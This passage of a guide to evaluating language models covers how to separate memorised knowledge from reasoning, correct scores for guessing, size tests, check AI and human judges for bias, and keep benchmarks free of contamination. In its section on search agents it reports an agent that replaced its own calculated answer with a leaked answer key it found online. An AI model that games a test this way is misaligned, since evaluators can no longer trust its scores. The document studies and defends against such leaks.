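Qwen3-4B scores 21 points higher than talkie, though it is less than a third of the size. This is partly because some questions concern things nobody knew in 1930. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on web text, and found that removing such questions from a broader set of tests roughly halved the gap between the two. The quantity and quality of the text must explain much of the rest. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 140 times as many as talkie. Scanning old books also introduces errors into the corpus. In one experiment, models trained on ordinary scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Some simple cleaning of the scans raised this to about 70%.

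Unlike talkie, current commercial models have also had long training in reasoning and tool use. A failure by talkie may therefore come from its size, its noisy text or its lack of such training, rather than from the subject's absence from its training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found, using fictional documents, that larger models need less exposure to learn a fact, so a large model may learn a subject that the same corpus mentions too rarely for a small model to learn.

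A small model's success is somewhat better evidence about larger models than its failure is. If a small model can reliably do a task without any training data on the subject, the task doesn't require such data, and a larger model probably doesn't need it either. This still wouldn't show whether the larger model uses ability or memory when it has both. Models trained only on old text won't catch up with larger modern models soon. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

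## Separating lack of knowledge from poor reasoning

Talkie's failures are hard to interpret because a small model trained on old text lacks many things at once. Testers face a milder version of this problem whenever they replace a famous subject with an obscure one, because the model may never have learned some of the background knowledge needed to understand the text.

Suppose an obscure novel describes a cottage with a catslide roof, which extends well below the main eaves on one side. A model that has never learned the word "catslide" will probably build an ordinary roof, however good its spatial reasoning is. A tester who concluded that the model can't build from a description would be mistaking a gap in its vocabulary for poor reasoning, the opposite of the mistake Karpathy's critics pointed out.

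A tester can separate lack of knowledge from poor reasoning by including the necessary facts in the prompt, namely the source text and a definition of any word that most readers would have to look up. If the tester marks the answers against a floor plan, the prompt should leave out the plan, but the text must then contain all the information needed to work out those answers.

Errors that remain after the tester supplies the relevant facts are more likely to be errors of reasoning. *FinEval-KR* (2025) tested this with financial problems. When the researchers removed key knowledge from the prompt, GPT-4o's reasoning accuracy fell by 28%. When they supplied the knowledge, it still got about 7.5% of the problems wrong. A tester can also ask about the facts separately. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) pairs each clinical reasoning task with questions about the facts behind it, and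 reports that six models often answered those questions correctly but still drew the wrong conclusion. In the cottage example, the tester could ask in a new conversation what a catslide roof is.

### Asking with and without the text

An open-book score alone doesn't separate what the model read from what it already knew, which was the problem with NovelQA's scores on famous novels. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50, so the text helped the first system far more. The tester should therefore test the model on both the famous subject and the obscure one, closed-book and open-book, with the same questions and the same amount of reasoning.

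If the questions have four options, some of the right closed-book answers are lucky guesses. Let k be the share of the answers that the model already knows. It gets these right and guesses the rest, so

closed-book score = k + 0.25(1 − k)

When the text is in the prompt, the model should still get the known answers right. Let u be its accuracy on the others, the ones it did not know beforehand. Then

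open-book score = k + u(1 − k)

(The closed-book score is an estimate of r from earlier sections. It is higher than k because it includes the lucky guesses.)

Suppose a model scores 61% closed-book and 78% open-book on a famous novel. Then k is (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.48, and u is (0.78 − 0.48) / 0.52, or 0.58. The next table compares these results with those for an obscure novel, whose scores are also invented.

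| Novel | Closed-book | Open-book | k | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 61% | 78% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Obscure | 26% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The famous novel has the higher open-book score but the lower u. The model could answer nearly half the questions about it without the text, and did worse on the rest. Anyone who saw only the open-book scores would wrongly conclude that the model was better at answering from the text of the famous novel.

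With a different number of options, c, the chance of guessing correctly, replaces 0.25, so k = (closed-book score − c) / (1 − c). *CLADE* (2026) uses this correction for five-option questions about drugs. A small model scored 25.1% on facts missing from the drugs' Wikipedia articles. Guessing would score 20%, so the model had learned only about 6.4% of the answers. The formula also works for NoCha's claim pairs, with c = 0.25. When the model writes its own answers, c is usually close to zero.

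### Where the correction can go wrong

The formula assumes that the model still gets the known answers right when it has the text. This may not hold, because a long text can distract the model or contradict what it learned. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), a study of Bengali cultural knowledge, cites an earlier finding by Alex Mallen and colleagues that adding context lowered accuracy on the most popular English subjects. In the Bengali study, context helped overall, but with context all the models did slightly worse on the most popular fifth of terms than on the next fifth. If the model in the example lost 5% of the answers it knew about the famous novel, u would be 0.62 instead of 0.58.

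The formula also assumes that the questions the model answers correctly closed-book are as hard to answer from the text as the others. This is unlikely for a famous novel, where the questions it misses will mostly be about small details, which are also harder to find in the text. That alone could explain why u is lower for the famous novel in the example. The tester can check the assumption by giving the text to human readers and comparing their scores on the questions the model got right closed-book with their scores on the ones it got wrong.

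Guessing on four-option questions doesn't always succeed a quarter of the time. A model can do better by ruling out options that don't fit, as with some of the questions about fictional events, but it can also do worse. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models tend to choose the best-known option, which lowers their scores when the right answer is an obscure name among famous ones. On one set of questions, correcting for this raised the accuracy of an older model, Falcon-7B, from about 25%, which looked like pure guessing, to 41%. For a novel, the tester should make the wrong options about as well known as the right one, for instance by taking all four from the same book.

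#### Answers the model knows but doesn't give

A model can fail a closed-book quiz on facts it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the next detail. They then asked about the same fact without the article. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

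The problem was worse for obscure subjects. On the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts, but it could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored. On the most-read fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Letting the model reason first narrowed the gap in recall from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. But even the least-read of these subjects has a Wikipedia page, so these results may not hold for a novel that nobody has written about.

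Small hints can help a model recall an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. Random and wrong first tokens lowered accuracy. Part of the improvement must come from the information in the correct token itself.

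The text in an open-book prompt is a much bigger hint. If it helps the model recall another 10% of the answers about the famous novel, k is really 0.58 and u only 0.48. The tester can detect this by adding a third run in which the model gets the text without the sentences that answer the questions. Any improvement over the closed-book score must come from reminders or from educated guesses based on the rest of the text. The tester can then calculate k from this score instead of the closed-book one.

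If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can also check individual answers. *ConSens* (2025) compares the perplexity of an answer with and without the text. An answer with a perplexity of 1.2 in both cases probably came from memory, while one whose perplexity falls from 9 without the text to 1.2 with it probably came from the text.

#### Finding the right passage

A model that fails with a whole novel in its prompt may reason well but overlook the relevant page. Xia therefore adds a run in which the model gets only the passages that contain the answer, and calculates how much of the possible improvement it achieves with the full text:

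share recovered = (full-text score − closed-book score) / (passage-only score − closed-book score)

Suppose the model scores 92% on the obscure novel when it gets only the relevant passages. The share recovered is (0.70 − 0.26) / (0.92 − 0.26), or two thirds. Of the 30 points the model lost with the full text, 22 came from having to work with a long text, and it still loses the other 8 when it gets only the relevant passages. The ratio is meaningless if the passages don't raise the closed-book score, and it can exceed 1 if other parts of the book also help. In Xia's controlled tests, open models with 8 billion to 24 billion parameters made less use of the same evidence when it was part of a long input.

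### How large the gap is in recent models

Recent models still tend to do better on familiar subjects, but most of the evidence comes from tests that don't supply the facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how many of the known facts about a person or thing a model could produce without help. GPT-5.4 produced 34% for the least popular subjects and 47% for the most popular, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from 35% to 47%. Popularity didn't always make the answers more reliable. The share of GPT-5.4's statements that were correct actually fell from 69% to 62%, whereas DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 48%. (Both models now have successors.)

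*CommonWhy* (2026) tests models on causal explanations involving particular people, places and things. It reports that DeepSeek V3.2 answered about 41% correctly overall, and that every model did worse when the people, places and things were obscure. The explanations require both facts and reasoning, so either missing knowledge or poor reasoning could explain the decline.

*MemoReason* (2026) is more useful here because its tasks supply a document. Each factual document has a fictitious counterpart with the same structure and questions that require the same steps. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the fictitious versions. When models failed on these, they rarely gave the answer from the factual version, which suggests that familiarity helps with more than copying a remembered answer. But some of the drop could still come from recall. If a model can answer 30% of the factual questions without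 the document and works out 80% of the rest from it, it scores 86% on the factual version and 80% on the fictitious one, even though it uses both documents equally well. Separating this effect from a real difference in reasoning requires the closed-book score on the factual version.

### Building matched pairs

The comparison works only if the famous and obscure items are otherwise alike. A matched pair is two items of the same form and difficulty, one about a well-covered subject and one about a little-covered subject.

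*CoLoTa* (2025) builds such pairs by replacing the famous people in a commonsense question with obscure ones, such as Virginia Raggi, a former mayor of Rome. Models that handled the original questions invented facts and made reasoning mistakes on the new ones. Swapping the names keeps the rest of the wording the same, but a model that has learned no facts about Raggi can't reason from them. To test reasoning, each question therefore needs a short text with the relevant facts about both people.

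With stories, the tester has to find two passages instead of editing one. It makes sense to choose the obscure passage first, because there are fewer options. If it describes a house with seven rooms in 900 words, the tester then looks for a passage of about the same length in a famous novel that describes a house of similar size. If the model gets the whole novel, the two books should also be similar in length, with the relevant passages at about the same point in each. The styles should match too, because the difference between a Victorian narrator's long sentences and plain modern prose could account for a gap in the model's scores. The questions should have the same form, such as which room is above the kitchen, and need the same number of steps to answer.

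An invented name like "Hrothvandel" might take five tokens where "London" takes one. According to *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), models hold frequent names, but not rare ones, as single units, though they copy rare names very reliably from the prompt. Long names should therefore matter less in open-book tests than in closed-book ones, where the model has to produce them from memory. A simple precaution is to ask questions whose answers are ordinary words, such as "pantry" or "north".

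Human readers provide the best check of difficulty. If readers with the text in front of them score 90% on one half of a pair and 70% on the other, the pair isn't matched. Readers may know the famous book too, so they should also take the closed-book quiz, and the tester can correct their scores in the same way. The tester should do all of this before the model answers anything, because afterwards it is tempting to drop a pair that gives an unwelcome result.

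### How many questions

A small test can easily show a gap where none exists, or miss a real one. The usual formula for the number of questions in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true scores the test should distinguish. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For scores of 70% and 60%, n is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 questions on famous subjects and 353 on obscure ones. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, does this calculation.

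The formula treats every question as independent, but questions about the same book are related. A book with a confusing plot lowers the scores on all of them. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per book and ρ measures how similar the results within a book are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 questions per book and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 690 questions, or 35 books.

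The number of books needed depends heavily on ρ, and 0.05 is only an assumption for novels. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured ρ for two benchmarks. Programming tasks from the same code project had a typical ρ of about 0.035. For mathematics problems made from the same template by changing names and numbers, it was about 0.74. At that value, a test with 20 questions per template would need more than 5,000 questions in each group. A tester who generates questions from templates should therefore use many templates and only a few questions from each. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources.

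Using fewer questions from more books also helps with novels. With five questions per book and a ρ of 0.05, each group needs only about 424 questions, but writing them requires reading 85 books. A thousand questions about a single book provide no more information than 20 independent ones. Testing a model on one famous novel and one obscure novel can therefore show how it handles those two books, but hardly anything about how it handles famous and obscure novels in general.

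Correcting for known answers adds uncertainty, so even a comparison of two particular books needs many questions. With 100 questions on each novel in the example, the values of u would have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.05, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.70 could easily be chance. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 460 questions per book, compared with about 250 for uncorrected scores the same distance apart.

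Ignoring the grouping makes results look much more certain than they are. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, tripled when the calculation accounted for the passages. In Qiu's mathematics example, a standard 95% interval for 100 problems from ten templates contained the true score only about half the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

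Matched pairs reduce the number of questions needed, because the tester can compare the two halves of each pair directly. Miller recommends paired comparison for two models that answer the same questions, and the same arithmetic applies here. If the results on the two halves have a correlation of 0.3, about 247 pairs are enough instead of 353, before allowing for the grouping by book. Asking each question several times also reduces the variance. In Miller's example, asking four times halves it, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, because that can change the score.

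### Scoring without favouring the famous subject

Scoring by program is safest where it is possible, as with multiple-choice answers or the connections between rooms. It is sometimes possible even for literary interpretation. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and a passage of literary criticism with a quotation missing. The model had to find the quotation, and a program compared its answer with the original. On 40 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 62.5% right and a human expert 55%. The seven novels are all famous, and Thai and Iyyer acknowledge that models may have memorised the quotations, so the test should also be run closed-book, without the novel, for comparison.

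Marking against a fixed answer can be too strict. On one item about *Frankenstein*, the expert and Gemini chose the same sensible quotation, but the critic had used a different one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that when judges marked 624 answers against reference answers alone, they wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. This could bias a comparison against the obscure book, whose answer key may come from a single reader who left out valid alternatives. A person should recheck every answer marked wrong, for both books.

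#### AI judges

An AI judge may ignore the answer key if it learned a different answer in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and told 13 models to mark strictly against the altered key. When the replacements were random, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the question set, and it often rejected answers that matched the key. The judges did worse when the replacement was a famous person than an obscure one.

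This matters most for altered texts. In the edited version of *The Old Man and the Sea*, the right answer is day 62, but a judge that has memorised the novel may mark day 85 as correct instead. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points, far less than GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its loss on science questions from 49 points to 66. Before relying on an AI judge, the tester should give it some right and wrong answers to the altered questions and check its marks.

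AI judges may also prefer familiar wording. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that most of the models tested rated low-perplexity text higher than people did. A description full of stock fantasy phrases could therefore receive a higher rating.

An AI judge of drawings might not use the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this by running the judge with and without the image. If a judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time with the image and 76% without it, the image adds only four percentage points of accuracy.

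#### Human judges

Information about a work can also bias people's judgement of it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. Participants were asked to choose the better example of each style. They chose GPT-4's version 55% of the time without labels, 48% with correct labels, and 62% with the labels swapped. The labels therefore shifted people's choices by nearly 14 points, compared with 34 points for 13 AI models doing the same task.

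These labels described who wrote the text, not how famous its subject was. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports a related effect in which AI reviewers rated identical research papers lower when the author's institution was less prestigious. Neither study shows that people overrate a scene because they recognise Bag End, but both are good reasons to check whether they do.

The same design would work for scenes. One group of judges sees a scene of a house in a hill with no title, another sees it with the title *The Hobbit*, and a third sees it with the title of an unknown novel. The difference between the two titled groups' judgements measures the effect of the name. Anyone who has seen the films can recognise Bag End without the title, so the judges should say afterwards whether they recognised it. It also helps to ask specific questions instead of requesting an overall rating, because a question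 like "Is every window set in a wall?" means the same thing for a famous house and an unknown one.

### What the results support

The next table assumes matched questions, enough books and judges who can't favour the famous subject.

| Famous subject | Obscure subject | What this supports | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High closed-book and open-book | At chance closed-book, high open-book | The model can work from an unfamiliar text | Whether the third run, without the answering sentences, also scores high |
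| High closed-book and open-book | At chance closed-book, low open-book | Success on the famous subject may depend on memory | Human scores, and whether the prompt defines rare words |
| Higher open-book score but lower u | Lower open-book score but higher u | Prior knowledge raised the famous subject's score | Whether its remaining questions are harder |
| Open-book score below closed-book score | Any result | The text distracts the model or contradicts what it learned | Whether the text and the answer key agree |
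| Any result | Well above chance closed-book | The model knows the subject, or the questions are easy to guess | Scores on the same kind of questions about invented facts |
| Low with the full text, high with only the relevant passages | The same | The model has trouble using a long text | Whether a shorter extract solves the problem |
| Low even with only the relevant passages | The same | The model reasons poorly on this kind of question | Whether human readers do well and the answer key is right |

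## Keeping a test valid after it is published

Publishing matched pairs starts to spoil them as tests. Readers discuss the obscure novel and post the answers, and the next training corpus may include the discussion and the answers. Coverage of the famous novel hardly changes, because it was already high. The gap between models' scores on the two novels could therefore shrink over the years even if models get no better at working from an unfamiliar text.

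### How an obscure subject becomes well covered

People discussing a test can give away its answers without meaning to. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions to an agent that searches the web as it works. On MedXpertQA, a fairly recent set, the agent retrieved both the question and its answer in 23 of 2,450 cases. The researchers blame such leaks from recent sets mainly on data-hosting sites, forum threads and papers about language models.

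Older tests have had more time to spread. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation sites and forums copy them freely. The agent found the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, nearly a quarter.

Material from a public test can also enter the next training corpus. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real fixes in public Python projects. In February 2026, 18 months after releasing it, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected, so the effect on scores is unclear. The code was also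 public before the test existed, so some of this exposure didn't come from the test.

Quality filters make leaked test questions a bigger problem. Developers usually train only on web pages that a program rates as high quality, and *Gaperon* (2025) reports that such programs tend to rate benchmark questions highly. If the filter keeps the top 5% of pages and a leaked question is among them, the question's share of the training data becomes about 20 times as large (1 / 0.05).

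Finally, developers can train on tasks of the same kind without seeing the test. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test illustrates its own rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver applies that rule to a new grid. The official scores come from puzzles that developers can't see. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), NVIDIA's NVARC team trained its model on 3.26 million samples, largely variations on artificial puzzles. The team won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private puzzles.

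*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that runs the competition, gives evidence that commercial models have also trained on such puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI, yet it used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The model must have learned the code somewhere, but this doesn't show how much training on the puzzles raised its score.

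### Training on the items or on the type of task

A model that trained on the items has seen the test's questions or answers, while one that trained on the type of task has practised on similar questions. The second model can still generalise in the sense used here, because it answers new questions correctly. Users benefit from that practice, so an architect who wants 3D scenes made from written descriptions should prefer a model that has practised on thousands of similar tasks.

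The same practice can spoil a comparison. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 open models from before and after November 2023, using the formula

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the level at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is the gain from more computing power above c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the broad exam, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers trained every model on the same practice material, θ fell to half a point on both.

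Memorised questions probably don't explain the original gap. On two other tests, newer models had no advantage when the researchers took the most probable answer as the model's choice, but they did when the researchers presented the same questions as lists of four options. A model that had memorised the questions should have done better in both formats, so the newer models probably just had more practice with lists of options.

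Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect with a mathematics model. Versions with extra reasoning training beat the original by 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished once all of them had been trained on the test's format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, so extra training can provide more than familiarity with the format.

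Practice on some tests can also carry over to others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes models that were trained on text resembling the questions in 39 benchmarks and remained competitive on a different set.

Whether practice counts as contamination therefore depends on the claim. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counted exposure to the type of task as contamination for claims about learning from a few examples, even when developers had deliberately trained on such tasks. A tester can't retrain a commercial model to give it equal practice, and Castillo's grid of animals and vehicles can't detect practice on drawing in general. But the tester can change the format, for example by asking for directions through a house instead of a three.js scene. If one model's lead then disappears, it may have come from practice with three.js.

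### Models that can search during the test

A model with web access can look up the answers during a test, even if it got every closed-book question wrong. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved copies of the exam, including the answers, that other people had uploaded to the data-sharing site Hugging Face. In one case, an agent replaced its own calculated answer with the uploaded one.

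When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, the score on the whole exam would fall by only about half a point (0.034 × 15). But the check covered only one site. Scores also fell when the agents could use only pages older than the exam, which suggests other recent pages had helped.

Wang and colleagues measured how much different kinds of leak helped agents on six medical tests. Agents did reliably better when they found a question with its answer, but not when they found only the question or a web address connected with the test. On the MedQA set, accuracy rose from 8% just before the agent found an answer to 90% just after. This overstates the effect, because the researchers counted an agent as wrong if it had not yet given an answer. They estimated that leaks inflated a whole test's score by up to 4%.

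Frequent leaks don't always raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but scored 99% with search and 97% without. Limiting an agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. The agent Valyu, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on a test made from PubMed articles.

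A search log can also mislead in the other direction, because the model may be searching only to confirm what it already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, with no tools and four attempts at each question, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test. When models could search, more than half of their queries started from their own ideas rather than from something they had found. The tester therefore needs a closed-book score for search agents too.

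#### Restricting and logging access

In a test based on one chapter of a novel, an agent that can search the web might find the rest of the book, a floor plan drawn by a reader or a thread correcting earlier answers. The simplest precaution is to switch off web access and put all the necessary text in the prompt.

If the test is about searching, every model should search the same saved collection of pages. A search engine's date filter is not enough. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recommends stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

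When an agent has to use the live web, the tester should save every query, every address and the text of every page it opens. A program can then calculate

overlap = length of the longest passage shared with the question / length of the question

If a page shares an unbroken run of 108 characters with a 120-character question, the overlap is 0.9, and somebody should check whether the page also has the answer. An AI judge can do this, but the one Wang and colleagues used missed about a sixth of the leaks on one set. The tester should then block the pages and repeat the affected questions. Leaving those questions out instead could bias the score, since they may be easier or harder than the rest.

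Publishing the logs lets others check the result, but Han and colleagues warn that it also spreads the questions. A tester could share the logs privately with reviewers and publish them once the test is no longer in use.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private items | Skilled authors, and less outside scrutiny | Developers train on similar public tasks |
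| Newly generated items | Writing and checking a generator | Models learn the format |
| Sources newer than the training data | Repeated writing and checking | The next models train on them |
| Marker strings | Almost nothing | Copies leave them out, or developers ignore them |
| Retiring a subject | Results no longer comparable with older ones | The damage comes before the decision |
| Closed-book checks on every new model | A little time for each release | They miss practice on the type of task |

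#### Private items

A private test item is no longer private once the tester sends it to a commercial model. The ARC Prize therefore has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each, one for its regular leaderboard and one for final competition scoring. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* some risk of leakage from the leaderboard set, because commercial systems have received it.

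Comparing a system's public and hidden scores can reveal overfitting, which is adapting too closely to the public items. The puzzle solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) scored 76.1% on the public puzzles used to tune it and 72.9% on hidden ones, which its designer takes as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 puzzles in each set, the difference has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a gap of 3 points is compatible with no overfitting or with quite a lot.

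Keeping test items secret also helps little if they closely resemble public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making hidden items out-of-distribution relative to all public examples. The foundation set up its own game studio to make such items, and checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If the separate programs take 400 and 600 lines and a joint one takes 450, the games are probably too similar. A tester with a set of hidden houses could likewise vary the layouts and how the text describes them.

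The strongest argument against private items is that they may contain mistakes that outsiders can't find. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test). The most common flaw was an automatic check that required a detail missing from the task description. Three experts had approved each task before release. However, these tasks were public, and models had partly memorised them.

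A reasonable compromise is to publish a few examples and let independent reviewers see the rest. The tester can also publish a hash of the hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When the tester releases the items, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are unchanged.

#### New items and recent sources

A generator like PhantomWiki can produce new test items with almost no effort, but if it is public, developers can also use it to produce training data. New items written by hand help only while they stay private. *PotARCin* (2026) introduced new grid puzzles partly because several leading models had probably trained on the old ones, but it then released the new puzzles on Hugging Face, where they too can end up in training data.

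The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built. It leaves out widely reported events because companies can add those to a model within days. All the models scored under 2% without search. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers solved about 30% of the questions on both. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM 5.1 beating DeepSeek v3.2 by 68 to 51 on BrowseComp but losing by 34 to 38 on LiveBrowseComp.

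This takes a lot of work. Three people tried to solve each question, and the designers dropped any question that one of them solved within half an hour. If everyone used the full half hour, this check alone took about 500 hours for the 335 questions that remained. Those questions are now public, and the facts behind them will already be in the training data of later models.

#### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary, is unique text that a test's makers put in its files. Developers can search their corpus for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it has almost certainly trained on one of those files. But *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a marker doesn't stop a developer who wants to inflate a score. Han and colleagues found copies of two tests whose uploaders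 had removed the string.

A model may reproduce a string with small mistakes. The method in *AgentFairBench* (2026) therefore measures

similarity = 1 − number of character edits / length of the string

If a model reproduces a 28-character string with two characters wrong, the fraction correct is 0.93. *AgentFairBench* uses the same string for its public files and its private items, so a model that reproduces it may have trained on either. Using a different string for each would show which set the model had trained on.

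Another option is to put the marker in the wording of the questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) tests this by rephrasing questions to carry a hidden statistical pattern, which a model learns if it trains on them. The pattern is harder to remove than a separate string, but the training experiments used models with only 1 billion parameters.

#### Retirement and repeated checks

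A tester should decide in advance when to stop using a subject. For the buildings in *Requiem for the Sun*, the limit might be a closed-book score of 20%, because a right answer is much weaker evidence of skill at that score than at 5%. The tester should give the closed-book quiz to every new model but hold back some questions for later, since each run reveals the questions used to another company.

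Before dropping the old subject, the tester should run the same models on it and its replacement, so that readers can link the two series of results. The old results should stay online with a warning. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for instance, now carries the label "Flawed".

### What to report with every result

The next table records the earlier test on *Requiem for the Sun*. The score for Llama 3.1 70B is real, but the tested model and its results are invented.

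| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | Building layouts in *Requiem for the Sun* (2002) |
| Coverage measures and date | Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.14% of the text (2025 study); name cloze on the tested model 6%; web search found no pictures of the buildings (both 1 December 2026) |
| Model and cutoff | Model X, version of 10 November 2026; training data ends in June 2026, according to the company |
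| Tools allowed | Code execution and screenshots; no web access |
| Closed-book score | 1 out of 20 on buildings, 2 December 2026 |
| Known exposure | Novel in the Books3 collection; questions unpublished, but sent to two commercial models |

If the company doesn't give a training cutoff, the tester should enter "unknown" and the model's release date. If naming the subject would spoil the test, the tester can describe it in general terms ("a fantasy novel from 2002") and give the title to reviewers. The tester should make a separate record for each new model, because the coverage, the closed-book score and the known exposure may all have changed.
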